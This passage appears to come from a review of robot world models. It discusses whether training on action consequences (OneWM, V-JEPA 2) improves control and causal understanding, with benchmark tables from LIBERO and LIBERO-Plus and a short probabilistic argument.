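The researchers also tested a component that receives the current view and a predicted video and infers which actions would produce that video. They trained it on the original tasks, then used it without further training on four new tasks for which they had adapted only the video predictor.

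| Information available to the component | Trained on demonstrations only | Trained on demonstrations and alternative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and predicted video | 21.5% | 84.0% |
| The same, plus instructions and past events | 44.5% | 47.0% |

After the component had trained on alternative actions, giving it instructions and past events made it less useful. It could probably use them to guess the usual action for a familiar task without working out which movement the video required, a shortcut that fails on a new task. Adding interventions to the training data was therefore not enough, because the component could still rely on cues that had little to do with what its actions caused.

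### Training on the consequences of actions

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, tested whether learning the consequences of known actions makes a robot better at choosing actions. All versions of their system started from WAN, used the same design and learned to predict both video and actions. In one version, the video predictions could not use the actions, and in another, they could use only noisy actions. The full system, OneWM, also trained on examples with the exact actions.

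OneWM succeeded in 95.0 percent of ordinary LIBERO tasks, compared with 92.5 and 92.6 percent for the other versions. The difference was larger on LIBERO-Plus, where the researchers changed the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Actions hidden from video | Noisy actions | OneWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 50.4% | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Layout | 62.4% | 63.1% | 71.1% |
| Camera position | 11.1% | 10.8% | 18.4% |
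| Wording of instructions | 73.9% | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| Background | 54.0% | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| Lighting | 84.2% | 81.9% | 79.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 47.7% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| Overall | 53.4% | 52.5% | 59.3% |

Every version learned to predict video, so the gains come from linking predictions to exact actions rather than from video training in general. The link did not help with changes in lighting or the robot's starting position. The result for starting positions is surprising, because a model that can predict how its commands move the arm should be able to start from a different position. In a simulation of larger kitchen tasks, OneWM succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.3 percent for the version with hidden actions. But on multi-step tasks that were not in the training data, the success rate rose only from 6 to 7 percent.

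Learning to choose actions also made the video predictions slightly more accurate. But accurate predictions did not guarantee good control, so measuring prediction quality alone could miss large differences in how well a robot performs. When Su, Lin and colleagues trained OneWM on a larger share of examples with exact actions, the quality of its predictions on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed, but its success rate there fell from 59.3 to 38.0 percent.

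### What a successful robot has learned about causes

A robot can succeed by imitation without knowing what its actions cause. Suppose people walk around a table on the left 70 percent of the time and on the right 30 percent. A model that copies their actions will go left 70 percent of the time. So will a model that first predicts the future and then chooses a matching action, because

Σ p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

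where h is what the robot has observed, a is its action, and the sum covers every possible future y. Yu uses this identity to show that the two kinds of model, with ideal training on the same demonstrations, end up with the same behaviour. Predicting video can make learning easier, as the tests with WAN suggest, but it does not by itself teach a robot what would happen if it did something unusual.

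V-JEPA 2 uses cause and effect more directly. It predicts the result of each possible action, and the software compares these predictions before the robot moves. When the robot then picks up a cup, this is evidence that the model has learned something about the effects of interventions. The navigation model of Tong and colleagues chooses routes in a similar way, but its plans have not been tested on a robot.

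The knowledge can still be rough, because a robot that keeps observing the scene can correct its mistakes. In one example from Assran and colleagues, the gripper had to move 10 centimetres, but the model's predictions favoured a move of about 5. If the model made the same proportional error each time, the gripper would be 5 centimetres from the target after one move, 2.5 after two and about 1 after three. Reaching the target would show that the model predicted the right direction, but not that it accurately predicted how far a command would move the arm.

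Success in many different conditions is better evidence of causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proved that any agent able to perform well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem does not apply to a robot that succeeds only in familiar conditions. V-JEPA 2 needed a carefully chosen camera position, and OneWM succeeded in fewer than one in five attempts when the camera moved. Such failures don't prove that a model lacks causal knowledge, since it may correctly predict the effect of pushing a cup but get the cup's position wrong. Researchers could test for causal knowledge separately by keeping the view the same and changing only the physics, for example by making the cup heavier or the table more slippery.
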